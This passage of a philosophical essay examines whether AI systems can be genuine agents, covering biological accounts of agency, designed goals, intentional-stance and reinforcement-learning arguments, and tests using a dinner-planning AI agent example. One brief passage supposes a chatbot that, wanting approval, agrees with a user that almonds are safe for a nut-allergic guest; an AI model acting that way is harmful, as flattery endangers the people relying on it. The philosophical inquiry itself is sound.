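Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), turned these ideas into three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent:

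- **Individuality.** The system sets itself apart from its surroundings by its own activity. It isn't enough for an observer or a designer to draw a line around it.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is the source of what it does to its environment, and doesn't merely undergo what the environment does to it.
- **Normativity.** The system regulates this interaction by norms that arise from its own conditions of survival.

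Two examples show why they need all three conditions. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual, and his tremor originates inside him, but it doesn't serve any norm of his, so it isn't something he does. When a cat carries her newborn kitten closer to keep it warm, the move helps the kitten survive, but the mother is the source of the move, so it isn't something the kitten does.

Fred Cummins objected that if we treat the cat and her kitten as one system, the source of the movement is inside that system. Tomczyk accepts this and concludes that an observer's interests partly determine where an agent begins and ends. This is a real problem for a theory meant to identify agents by their internal workings, but a limited one, because no choice of boundary makes the kitten alone the source of the movement.

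### A bacterium, a robot and a language model

A bacterium swimming towards sugar is the standard case in which all three conditions hold. Its metabolism makes both its internal machinery and the membrane that separates it from the water. Because it produces itself in this way, some substances are good for it and others are bad. Sugar feeds it, while a poison might break down its membrane. The bacterium alternates between swimming straight and tumbling at random, and by changing this pattern in response to the sugar, it tends to move towards higher concentrations. None of this requires the bacterium to picture the sugar or decide to look for it.

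In the late 1940s, William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, built small wheeled "tortoises" that could return to a lighted charging hutch when their batteries ran low. Many robot vacuum cleaners now do something similar. Such a robot meets the asymmetry condition fairly well, since it sets off without anybody pushing it. It does worse on individuality, because it doesn't make or repair any of its parts, and the manufacturer decided its boundaries.

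The robot's normativity is less clear. Returning to the charger resembles feeding because it keeps the robot working. But an engineer chose the battery level at which the robot turns back, and the robot's existence doesn't depend on reaching the charger. If it gets stuck under a sofa and runs out of power, it loses some hours of running time until someone recharges it, whereas a starved bacterium can't be restarted.

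In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. They find that these systems lack individuality, because people build and maintain the model, and it is hard even to say what the system is. It might be the text passing through the model, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

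Barandiaran and Almendros find no normativity in language models either, since nothing threatens a model if it gives a bad answer. During training, a "loss function" measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and the training procedure adjusts the model to reduce this number. They point out that people supplied this standard from outside. They add as evidence that a language model can find its mistakes when asked, but doesn't notice them otherwise. This last point is out of date, because models trained to reason at length often go back and correct a step before they answer, without being asked. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that the standard behind these corrections still comes from training, but then their argument depends entirely on where the standard came from.

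They reach a mixed verdict on asymmetry. A plain chatbot only reacts to prompts, and they compare its operation to something rolling downhill along a fixed path. When engineers add memory, planning and tools, the text the model writes changes what it will do next, so the model partly shapes its own path. An AI agent that receives one request for a dinner and then sends thirty emails can reasonably be considered the source of most of them.

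| Condition | Bacterium | Robot seeking its charger | Language model set up as an AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuality | Makes its own parts and membrane | Fixed parts and a boundary set by the maker | No parts of its own making and no clear boundary |
| Interactional asymmetry | Swims towards food by its own power | Sets off for the charger by itself | Partly, since its own output steers later steps |
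| Normativity | Sugar is good for it because of its metabolism | An engineer set the battery threshold | People set the standards, and failure doesn't endanger it |

### Two biological cases against machines

Jaeger gives the most sweeping version of the argument from life. An organism's first goal is to go on living, and "nobody told it to do so". An algorithm receives its task, data and the environment it runs in from somebody else. He thinks more parameters and data won't change this, because agency depends on a system's organisation rather than its size.

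Jaeger concedes that programmers can imitate self-production. John von Neumann showed how patterns on a grid could reproduce themselves, and in some computational models the operations can rewrite the program's own rules. But Jaeger doubts that any such simulation would capture everything an organism can do. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, but a cell has no such separation. The enzymes that read the genes are products of genes, and they work only after folding into the right shape, under conditions that the whole cell maintains. He predicts that if anyone ever creates a generally intelligent artificial system, it will come out of a biology laboratory.

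This is a good account of how cells differ from computers, and it supports premise 3 for existing machines. It gives less support to premise 2. Jaeger calls organisms' agency "natural agency" and says that it requires no thought or intention. A system could therefore lack natural agency and still form intentions, unless intentions require natural agency, which needs a separate argument. He also argues that algorithms aren't agents because they do everything on somebody else's behalf. But a lawyer who acts on behalf of her client is still an agent.

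Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, are a little more cautious. They judge it unlikely that machines could develop even minimal agency, and say that when a machine appears to have some, it reflects the agency of the people who made it. Their reasons go beyond self-production:

- Organisms are precarious, since they must find food and avoid becoming it.
- Organisms have a history. A flame can start anywhere, but an organism comes from an earlier organism.
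- What an organism does is inseparable from the particular materials it consists of, whereas one can make a hammer from many materials.
- An AI system can't produce or maintain its own hardware.

They also ask who would judge whether an AI system's actions had succeeded, the system or its creator.

A strict historical requirement would exclude too much. The first living things had no living parents, so they couldn't have been agents, however well they fed and repaired themselves. The appeal to materials is also weaker than it looks. Life as we know it depends on particular molecules, but a mechanical valve can do the work of a natural heart valve. This shows that function and material can sometimes be separated, though not that one could replace everything in an organism.

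The question about success is more useful. The user presumably decides whether the AI agent arranging the dinner has succeeded. An employer likewise decides whether a cook has succeeded, but the cook also has her own view of how the meal went and may think her employer is wrong. A machine that could only report its employer's verdict would lack that independent judgment.

In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) call AI agents "agentic" because they give the impression of agency. They reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present are arguably all biological. This distinction in terminology doesn't settle which of the two properties a practical agent needs.

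### Must goals serve survival?

Premise 2 connects having goals with staying in existence. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda thinks that we shouldn't define goals in terms of this connection. He favours an ecological account, developed by Denis Walsh, on which a system has a goal if it tends to reach some state under many different conditions by adjusting what it does to whatever helps or hinders it. For example, a cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle jumps, so we can tell that catching the gazelle is its goal without first looking at its metabolism.

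Fulda has two objections to the organisational account. The first is that it gives the wrong kind of explanation. If we say that a bacterium swims up a sugar gradient because this helps keep it alive, we describe a cause and an effect. We leave out that the bacterium would have done something else to get the sugar if the sugar had been elsewhere, or if one way of reaching it had failed. For Fulda, an explanation by goals has to include those alternatives, because a goal requires whatever means the circumstances call for.

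His second objection is that many goals have little to do with survival. An animal may try to eat a particular insect, miss it, and go on living. Moreno and Mossio could answer that the animal's survival still depends on eating insects in general, since it would starve if it missed every one. This reply seems fair for eating but is harder to extend to goals such as finishing a crossword.

The AI agent shows at least some of the pattern that reveals the cheetah's goal. If the chosen caterer is closed, it tries another, and if the allergy had been to fish, it would have searched for menus without fish. Fulda's account might therefore seem to favour machines having goals of their own, but he says that the goals of thermostats and guided missiles are derivative, because designers determined them. He also keeps the organisational account as an explanation of how organisms manage to be agents,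 much as physicists explain honey's viscosity by its molecules without defining viscosity in terms of honey.

Fulda says that a bacterium's goals are intrinsic because they belong to its overall pattern of behaviour, not because they are physically inside it. But a missile's turning towards its target also belongs to the missile's overall pattern of behaviour, so to exclude the missile, Fulda needs the separate claim that a designed goal can't be intrinsic.

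James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne challenge the biological starting point in *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (Journal of Evolutionary Biology, 2025). They argue that biologists don't need a special concept of agency to explain flexible, goal-directed behaviour in organisms, because feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain it better. They also find no evidence that thinking of organisms as agents has helped experimental research.

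If they are right, a swimming bacterium is more like a very complicated thermostat than Jaeger supposes, and the argument from life loses its model example of a system with goals of its own. This wouldn't show that machines have goals, since perhaps neither bacteria nor machines have any. A concept that is useless to experimental biologists can also mark a difference that matters to philosophers, but anyone who relies on that difference can no longer appeal to biology to support it.

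People who knowingly act against their own survival raise a more direct problem. A prisoner on hunger strike to get her friends released knows that each day without food makes her more likely to die, yet it would be absurd to say that the goal isn't hers. Jaeger says in a footnote that most self-sacrifice among organisms benefits their offspring or relatives, and that human suicide is a curious exception, which takes considerable effort because the instinct to survive is so strong. That may explain why such behaviour is rare, but not why the prisoner's goal is her own. If anything, the effort her strike takes seems to show how firmly she has adopted the goal.

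A defender of premise 2 could retreat to the weaker claim that only something that depends on its own activity to survive can have goals, even if its goals don't serve its survival. The prisoner's body is still maintaining itself as well as it can, so she would no longer be a counterexample. But the defender would then have to explain what her metabolism contributes to a goal that doesn't serve her survival.

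Barandiaran and Almendros answer that norms can also come from a second kind of self-maintenance, in which a person's habits support one another and make up an identity. Their own example is a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right because she thinks of herself as a philosopher. Similarly, the prisoner may be preserving herself as a loyal friend at the cost of her life. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) gives a continuous account of this kind, from self-maintaining protocells (simple forerunners of cells) to human autonomy.

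This fits human goals much better than survival does. It also weakens the case against machines, because the prisoner's norms come from a network of habits, and it isn't obvious that only a living body could support one. Barandiaran and Almendros say that using a language model leaves no trace in the model, and they compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. An AI agent that keeps notes from one task to the next is a little closer to having habits. If it records that it always asks caterers twice about allergies, reads the note next time, and asks twice again, the habit helps to sustain itself. This is very little compared with a human life, but the difference now looks like one of degree.

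### Could a machine keep itself in existence?

Premise 3 restricts the right kind of self-maintenance to organisms. Tomczyk points out that being alive isn't one of the three conditions set by Barandiaran and colleagues, who did not restrict their definition to living organisms. Her first example is a person working so closely with a device, such as a smartphone, that the two form a single system. She argues that this system meets all three conditions even though it isn't alive as a whole. Her second example is a group that makes and enforces its own norms.

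Both examples depend on living people, a problem Tomczyk herself acknowledges. The person supplies the values that the person-and-smartphone system pursues. John Mingers raised a further difficulty for groups. A cell produces its own parts, but a club doesn't produce its members, who can also leave it or join other clubs. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann tried to avoid this difficulty by treating communications rather than people as the parts of a social system, since one communication leads to another. Mingers replied that communications don't produce one another without people communicating.

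Tomczyk's examples show that an agent can have some parts that aren't alive, but not that it could have no living parts at all. She leaves wholly artificial systems for separate discussion, though she expects that if anyone builds an autonomous one, it will work like an organism without being biologically alive.

We can imagine such a system. Suppose a group of robots runs a factory on a remote island. They dig up ore, generate power, and make spare parts for the factory and for each other. Salt air corrodes everything, so the whole system would collapse within a few years if the robots stopped working. Every part of it exists because of the work of other parts, and the robots move their mines and power plants when conditions change. Nobody has built anything like this, and Soto and Sonnenschein are right that present AI systems can't make their own hardware. But premise 3 has to rule out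 such a system permanently, and a list of what today's machines can't do isn't enough to do that. Jaeger would object that the robots' software is still separate from their hardware. He would then have to explain why this separation matters once the hardware depends on what the software does.

The island also shows that self-maintenance alone doesn't make a system good at practical reasoning. The robots might follow fairly simple routines, without being able to compare long-term plans or give up one project for another. They would then be worse at practical reasoning than an AI agent that can arrange dinners but can't maintain itself.

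A second imaginary case challenges premise 2. Suppose one AI agent has to pay for its own server out of the commission it earns from caterers, and the operator will delete it if it can't pay. Another AI agent is identical except that a foundation has paid for its server indefinitely. Both compare menus in the same way and correct the same mistakes. Only the first depends on its own activity to continue existing, but it is hard to believe that this alone gives it goals of its own.

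Barandiaran and his colleagues can reply that paying a bill isn't self-production, and that the first AI agent faces a threat only because the operator has chosen to impose one. That is reasonable, but it means that what matters is making one's own parts rather than having something to lose. Making one's own parts has a much less intuitive link to having goals.

The opposite case supports the same conclusion. Suppose a drug stopped the cook's cells from ever wearing out and removed her need for food and sleep. She would lose some of her old reasons for acting. But there is no reason to think she would stop wanting her friends to come on Saturday, or that her wish to keep nuts away from her guest would stop being hers.

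### Goals that somebody else set

A different argument often accompanies the argument from life, and would apply even to the robots on the island:

1. Designers or users set the goals of an artificial system.
2. A goal that somebody else set for a system isn't the system's own.
3. So artificial systems have no goals of their own.

The purpose a thing has for its maker is different from the goals the thing itself pursues. A saucepan has a purpose but no goals. A couple might have a child so that someone will inherit the farm, but inheriting it may never become one of the child's own goals. So being made for a purpose doesn't determine whether something has goals. Jaeger writes that algorithms are tools, and he is right about why people make them, but that leaves open whether a particular algorithm pursues goals of its own.

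Premise 2 concerns a maker who also succeeds in giving the thing a goal. The obvious comparison is upbringing. The cook's parents deliberately taught her, through praise, scolding and example, that guests come first. She now cares about her guests because other people wanted her to. If premise 2 were true without exception, neither hospitality nor much else that she values would be her own goal.

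Someone might object that a person's parents only developed desires she already had, and that her most basic desires came from evolution. Evolution differs from design because natural selection has no intentions, so nobody chose that human beings should get hungry or love their children. But it is less clear why this difference should matter. Suppose we discovered that aliens had guided human evolution so that parents would love their children. A father who heard this would be astonished, but he wouldn't conclude that the love he felt was the aliens' rather than his own.

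We can also imagine a woman who loves feeding people because a geneticist altered her as an embryo so that she would. At thirty she turns down a better-paid job to open a restaurant, and she spends her evenings improving the menu. Another woman has the same temperament by chance and makes the same choices. It would be strange to say that only the second woman has a goal in running her restaurant.

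The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a more extreme case for the debate about free will. A goddess who can predict everything in a deterministic world assembles a fertilised egg in a particular way so that the man who develops from it will do a certain thing thirty years later. He thinks it over and does it. Philosophers disagree about whether he acts freely and whether he is responsible. But few would deny that he does something on purpose, except those who, like Steward, think determinism rules out action altogether. So even if being designed undermines someone's responsibility, it doesn't follow that it undermines their agency.

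The restaurant owner still differs from an AI agent in some ways. She can come to question the desire she was born with. If she learned about the geneticist, she might feel resentment and decide to close the restaurant, or think about it for a week and carry on. She also wants many other things, such as sleep, money and time with her sister, which she can weigh against her love of cooking. An AI agent whose only end is the task in its instructions has nothing of its own on which to base an objection to that task.

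Continuing control matters as well. The geneticist did his work once, before she was born. If he could change what she wanted every morning by radio, and she pursued each new desire as readily as the last, we would begin to doubt that any of them was hers. An operator can do something like this to many AI agents by replacing their instructions. Parents can't do it to a grown child, and even with a small child they have to take into account what the child already wants.

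These differences don't depend on whether there was a designer. A brainwashed person who can't question his new beliefs has the same problem as an AI agent that can't question its instructions, although nobody designed him. A machine with stable goals that could weigh them against each other and drop one for a reason would resemble the restaurant owner in these respects, even though engineers had built it. Premise 1 isn't always true either. A designer can fail to produce the goal she had in mind, as with the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again, and some systems acquire goals by learning.

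### "Computers don't give a damn"

John Haugeland made a related complaint in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), where he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". He argued that understanding an ordinary story takes more than knowing facts and the meanings of words. A reader also has to grasp why a character feels ashamed, or why an insult hurts. Haugeland thought that only someone who cares about who she is, as a person whose life goes on over time, can care about things like guilt, achievement or death, and that only such a being can really read.

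Applied to action, the complaint is that a machine may work towards a result that doesn't matter to it. This seems true of a thermostat. But people also pursue goals they don't care about. A bored clerk who books caterers all day may not care whether anybody enjoys the food, but he still books them intentionally. He does it for his wages, and he wants the wages for something else. If we keep asking him Anscombe's question "Why?", we will eventually reach something he does care about.

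So the better version of Haugeland's complaint is that an agent must care about something, though not about everything it does. If we keep asking why the AI agent is doing something, its answers might be "to find out whether the sauce contains nuts", then "to keep the guest safe", and finally "because the user asked for it". Whether it can properly stop there depends on how it treats the user's request. If it would follow any instruction in the same way, including one to serve the guest walnuts, it is hard to see what it cares about, except perhaps obedience. This is less obvious if it would refuse that instruction or ask whether the user had made a mistake.

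Haugeland's complaint gives little support to the argument from life. A bacterium maintains itself by making its own parts, and it dies if it fails, but it doesn't care who it is, and it can't feel shame or follow a story. On his view, making one's own parts isn't enough for caring, and he would need a further reason to think it necessary.

Part of caring is a pattern in what someone notices and does. A cook who cares about a guest with a nut allergy reads labels that nobody asked her to read, and throws out a finished sauce when she finds almond oil in it. To look for this pattern in an AI agent, one could leave a guest's allergy out of its instructions, have the guest mention it in passing in an email about parking, and see whether the agent gives up a caterer it has already chosen. Another part of caring is the dread the cook would feel if her guest began to cough. A being without consciousness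 couldn't feel that dread, but the cook deliberately throws out the sauce before she feels any.

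## The case that an artificial system can be a practical agent

Even if agency doesn't require a living body, an argument that a machine can be an agent still has to identify something that makes a system an agent and show that an artificial system could have it. Some philosophers start from how well we can explain a system's behaviour by its beliefs and goals, and others start from how the system came to behave as it does.

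### Explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals

Someone playing chess against a computer can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without knowing anything about its circuits. Daniel Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up. He defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance.

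List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, develops this idea into an argument that we can put as follows:

1. If beliefs, goals and choices explain a system's behaviour clearly better than any other description does, that is good evidence that the system is an agent.
2. They explain the behaviour of some AI systems clearly better than any other description does.
3. So there is good evidence that some AI systems are agents.

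For Dennett, being predictable in this way is all there is to being an intentional system. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer, so he treats a successful explanation only as evidence of agency. He compares it to a driving licence, which is a sign that its holder can drive but isn't the ability itself.

Because List is asking about free will, his checklist has three conditions:

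- **Intentional agency.** The system can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to what it does.

The condition of causal control involves two claims about what the agent would do in other circumstances. Suppose the AI agent arranging the dinner turns down a caterer who cooks with nut oil. Its goal of keeping nuts out made the difference if the agent would have accepted the caterer without that goal, and if, with the goal, it would also turn down such caterers in similar circumstances. If the agent would have refused anyway because the caterer was too expensive, the goal made no difference. The exact pattern of numbers in the computer's memory didn't make the difference either, because many slightly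 different patterns would have led to the same refusal.

Premise 1 may seem to admit too much, since we can say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees. List replies that we can explain a thermostat just as well by treating it as a switch, and that we can also explain a chess computer by a rule that gives the next position for every position on the board. He therefore ascribes choice to a system only where doing so explains its behavior clearly better than the alternatives. He admits that the rule for the chess computer may have to mention the measure by which it ranks moves, in which case the explanation still in effect describes the computer as choosing.

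Another difficulty is that the best explanation of a system may depend on who needs it. A being that could follow every operation in a data centre might predict the AI agent's next email without mentioning goals. List can reply that the system is still an agent and that this being has merely found another way to predict it. If the being knew only the operations that took place, it would also miss a pattern in the agent's behaviour, such as that it would have written to someone else if the caterer had been shut. But complexity alone doesn't make a system an agent. Nobody can follow a thunderstorm molecule by molecule, yet attributing goals to it doesn't help us predict it.

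Premise 2 is an empirical claim. List cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models form representations of space and time that hold up when the wording of the prompt changes. This is evidence that the models have something like beliefs about where cities are, but much weaker evidence that they have goals.

### A choice in a deterministic program

Dennett sometimes argued that free choice doesn't require alternatives. His example was Martin Luther, who supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." List thinks Luther could have recanted, though not without abandoning his values. List therefore needs to explain how a program could have alternatives if its present state and input determine what it does next.

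His answer is that we can describe the same system in more or less detail. Suppose the AI agent wants a nut-free dinner and believes that two caterers, Alder and Birch, are equally suitable. Call this state S. Many different patterns in the computer's memory would count as S, but to keep the example small, suppose there are four:

| Detailed state | What the program does next |
| --- | --- |
| s₁ | Books Alder |
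| s₂ | Books Alder |
| s₃ | Books Birch |
| s₄ | Books Birch |

Only one outcome is possible given that the system is in the detailed state s₁, but both are possible given only that it is in the less detailed state S. List argues that because beliefs and goals belong to the less detailed description, the alternatives at that level are the ones that matter for choice.

The same reasoning applies to a tossed coin. If we hold fixed only that the coin is spinning, it can land either way, but it has no choice. Having alternatives of this kind therefore does little to distinguish an agent from a coin, and the case that the system is an agent rests mostly on the other two conditions. Someone who agrees with Steward will add that s₁ had already settled which caterer the system would book.

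List doesn't deny that the program's operations were determined. He points out that economists and political scientists explain what shoppers and voters do by assuming they choose between options, without finding out whether their brains are deterministic. Choices can also be predictable. List's friends know he will order a drink without alcohol, but the choice is still up to him. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts that sense of "could have done otherwise" for people but denies it to a machine only because its program is deterministic. It won't persuade someone who thinks people could have done otherwise in a stronger sense.

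### Learning from consequences

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks at a system's past instead. He begins with Fred Dretske's view that behaviour is action when thought controls it, and that this control has to come from learning. For example, a bird that learns to eat red pellets has a visual state that occurs when red pellets are in view. It comes to peck in that state partly because the state correlates with red pellets.

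Butlin objects that an image classifier meets the same conditions. To train AlexNet, a well-known classifier from 2012, its developers showed it pictures, compared its answers with the correct labels, and adjusted the program to make the correct answers more likely. AlexNet learned to respond to pandas with "panda", but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. It has a function, but so does a heart, which isn't an agent.

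According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, so it could never learn to give an answer for the sake of what follows. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, was in a different position. It received the picture on the screen and the score, but nobody told it the right move. Some moves score nothing and yet are necessary for reaching the points. DQN learned such moves by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after doing a in situation s. A simple version of its rule for revising the estimate is

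Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action that currently looks best there. The number γ sets how much later rewards count, and the learning rate α sets how far each experience shifts the estimate. If the new situation is promising, the estimate for a goes up even when R is zero. Over many games, this raises the estimates for earlier and earlier moves in the series that led to the points.

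Butlin's argument is then quite short:

1. A system is an agent if it produces outputs because it has learned, or worked out from what it has learned, that they help bring about later rewards.
2. Some artificial systems trained by reinforcement learning do this.
3. So some artificial systems are agents.

On this view, agency depends on history. Suppose engineers record what DQN does in every situation, then train a second program by giving it DQN's move as the correct answer each time. The second program might play equally well, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its own training never depended on the moves' outcomes. He also accepts that a chance duplicate like Swampman wouldn't at first be an agent, which is hard to believe of a duplicate cook who throws out the walnuts. But the case for artificial agents doesn't need this part of his view, because if history didn't matter,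 the second program might be an agent too.

### The devaluation test

Making a reward worthless, as with the rat whose food made it ill, can also distinguish between artificial learners that store only how much reward each action has produced and those that store what each action leads to.

Suppose a system has learned that its left lever yields food, worth 10 to it, and its right lever yields water, worth 6. It then discovers, while away from the levers, that food has become worthless. If the system consults a model, it has stored both what each lever yields and how much each outcome is worth. It changes the value of food to 0, works out that pressing the left lever is now worth 0, and presses right at once.

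A system with stored values has only the numbers 10 and 6. Neither number contains information about food, so news about food doesn't change them. The system lowers its estimate for the left lever only by pressing it and receiving a reward of zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no later rewards to consider, each such press multiplies the estimate by 0.9.

| Left presses since food lost its value | Estimate for the left lever |
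| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 8.10 |
| 3 | 7.29 |
| 4 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 5.90 |

It therefore presses left five more times before its estimate falls below 6 and it switches.

This set-up is too simple to show agency by Butlin's own standard. It is a multi-armed bandit problem, a choice among options with fixed chances of reward. Butlin says systems built for such problems generally aren't agents, because nothing they do changes the situation they face next.

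We can repair the example by adding a step. Suppose the left lever opens a door to a room where the system can only eat the food. With the same learning rate, and with later rewards counted in full, the first worthless meal doesn't lower the estimate for the lever, because the system updated that estimate when the door opened, while its estimate for eating was still 10. The worthless meals lower the lever's estimate only on later rounds. After n presses the estimate is 10 × 0.9ⁿ × (1 + n/9), which first falls below 6 after fourteen presses. A system with a model still switches immediately.

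On Butlin's account, both systems in the longer version can be agents, since both have learned to press a lever for what it makes possible. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, adds that systems which use a model to search ahead are capable of something we may reasonably call action for reasons. The lever example suggests why. The system with the model has counterparts to the desire and belief that make up a reason on Davidson's account, and changing either one changes its behaviour to match. The other system acquired its habit because pressing the lever yields food, but this fact no longer guides what it does.

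This may set too low a standard for acting for reasons. Butlin describes a simple algorithm called R-Max that uses one table of what each action leads to and another of the rewards, and calculates a fixed number of steps ahead. It can choose means to an end, but it can't assess whether the end is worth pursuing. So it has at most one part of the ability the cook uses when she decides whether to give a dinner at all.

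Failing the test doesn't prove that a system lacks the power, either. A cook may reach for her usual brand of stock a minute after reading that it now contains nuts. She has the power but has failed to use it.

Testers could give an AI agent a version of the same test. Suppose the agent always books one caterer because of a discount, and the discount then ends. Testers should look at its next booking rather than ask it what it would do, because a language model's training data may include descriptions of devaluation experiments, which would let it give the expected answer.

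### Goals without desires

In 2022 Butlin argued that basic language models weren't agents. Their developers trained them to predict the next word of existing texts, so during training their outputs never affected their later inputs. When such a model writes text, each word becomes part of its input, but the model hasn't learned to use this. Developers now also train many models by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, so the argument doesn't cover today's AI agents.

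*Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides, compares Butlin's later view with that of Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini. Both sides discuss Smallville, a simulated town of 25 characters that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. At each step, software gathers a character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories, and prompts a language model for the character's next action. It then carries out that action and records the result. One character, given the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited others and coordinated the event.

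Butlin counts these characters as agents. He considers basic chatbots borderline. Chatbots trained on people's ratings qualify, with the reservation that their training rewards single replies rather than whole conversations. The clearest case is Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts and uses what it learns in later ones.

However, Butlin doubts that the characters in Smallville have desires. He uses Warren Quinn's example of Radioman, who turns on every radio he finds but sees nothing good in doing so. Radioman's urge moves him towards a result, yet it seems to give him no reason to pursue it. Butlin therefore thinks a desire must play a part in real practical reasoning, and must come from a process that tends to make a creature's desires fit together. People drop some desires after frustration and endorse others on reflection. The characters in Smallville can reflect on their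 memories, but their designers fixed their goals.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that such characters plausibly have desires. They say the characters' goals differ from an addict's cravings because the characters reason about how to achieve wider objectives. This dispute bears more on whether such systems have interests than on whether they act. Radioman surely turns on the radios intentionally, and an AI agent could likewise intend to book a caterer without wanting anything in Butlin's richer sense.

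### What does a chatbot want?

A third argument doesn't depend on how a system learned. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them explains its behaviour well:

1. A system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour.
2. Some beliefs and desires make good sense of what a chatbot does.
3. So the chatbot has those beliefs and desires.

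Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this to how models use words. They first defend the idea that language models transmit people's information as a photocopier does, so even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from human texts. But a model can also produce a new name and use it for something new, in which case no earlier text gave the name its reference. If the model had beliefs, desires and intentions, it could have meant the name to refer to that thing, as a person would. Interpretationists can accept this explanation without supposing that the model is conscious.

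Goldstein and Harvey Lederman ask what in particular ChatGPT wants. An interpreter could say that it wants to produce likely text, to help the user, or to win the user's approval. We can tell these desires apart by finding cases where they would lead to different behaviour. If a user misspells every word of a question, more misspelled text is a likely continuation, but a chatbot normally gives a correctly spelled answer. If the user insists that almonds are safe for a guest with a nut allergy, a chatbot that wanted approval would agree, and one that wanted to help would object. If a chatbot sometimes objected and sometimes gave in, neither desire would fit all its behaviour, and an interpretationist would have to say that it wants both to some degree or that there is no definite answer.

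Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider whether language models have representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions in several theories of representation. Dispositions to act matter more for practical agency, because a system could represent a great deal and still have no settled tendency to pursue anything.

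Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a bolder case for AI cognition. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answered a question or made a suggestion. Answering a question normally involves understanding it and believing something about the subject, and making a suggestion normally involves an intention. So anyone who accepts these observations has reason to accept that ChatGPT has a whole network of mental states. Opponents object that the system lacks something cognition requires, such as a body, contact with what its words refer to, or the capacity for pleasure. Cappelen and Dever reply in each case that cognition doesn't require it or that the system has it.

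We do tend to reason like this about people. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) points out that if people produced similar text, we would assume that they wanted to give cooperative replies. But the argument depends on whether "answered" means the same thing for a chatbot as for a person. When a cash machine asks for a PIN, we don't infer that it is curious. A chatbot's "answer" supports more predictions than the cash machine's "question", since the chatbot can usually rephrase, defend or withdraw it. That makes the ordinary description a reasonable place to start, but each further step in the network needs its own evidence, because a system might understand a question about Saturday's dinner without intending anything for Saturday.

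### "As if" and other doubts

A critic can accept that all these explanations are useful and still say that the system only behaves as if it had goals. Keshet makes this objection to the intentional stance. A thermometer that shows 22 degrees in a cold room is malfunctioning, he says, but it isn't mistaken, because the reading means nothing to the thermometer. He thinks a language model's states likewise have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

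List answers that a low-level description doesn't make a higher-level one false, just as a full account of the shopper's nerves and muscles leaves it true that he is shopping for butter. This removes one reason for saying "as if", but it doesn't show that the higher-level description is true. A thermometer does nothing further with a wrong reading. But if an AI planning agent wrongly records that a caterer is nut-free, the record affects which menus it reads and what it tells the guest, and a later email from the caterer can lead it to correct the record and cancel. A state that works this way has at least some significance within the system, though Keshet may mean more than this by "meaning".

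A language model's answers may also vary with the wording of the question. Keshet describes a model that says in one context that people ought to keep promises and in another justifies breaking them. This is evidence against the model having a stable opinion about promises, but it doesn't show that the model has no stable states at all. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, whom List cites, argue that accurate beliefs could be useful to a system even if its training rewards only good predictions. They also argue that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

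To test whether a system has the goal of keeping nuts out of the meal, a tester could phrase the dinner request in twenty ways without changing the facts, then change one fact while keeping the phrasing. A system with that goal should make much the same choices across the twenty phrasings, but different ones if the guest is allergic to fish instead.

### Sampling and choosing

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and software then selects one. The software can draw at random according to the probabilities, restrict the draw to the few most likely options, or always take the most likely one. Keshet argues that the random draw adds variety but does not give the model authorship. He says the same of models that generate several lines of reasoning and pick one, because they select by likelihood, consistency or an outside score and don't, in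 his view, recognise reasons as reasons.

But engineers can remove the random draw without changing most of the behaviour, so a defender of artificial agency need not locate choice there. Suppose we run the dinner request 100 times. The emails differ in wording every time, but in 98 runs the AI agent rejects the caterer who cooks with nut oil. The draw explains why the wording varies, but something else explains the consistent rejections. If the runs split evenly between two equally good caterers, the draw settles a tie, as a coin might for the cook. An even split over whether to reject the caterer who uses nut oil would be much worse for the defender, because the outcome would then depend on chance when it was supposed to depend on the goal.

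As part of his case, Keshet says that training conditions a model on the actual preceding text, never on its own output, and that sampling happens only after training. That describes learning to predict existing text, but not reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own attempts and the training procedure adjusts it according to how they turn out. According to Butlin, this difference can make a system an agent.

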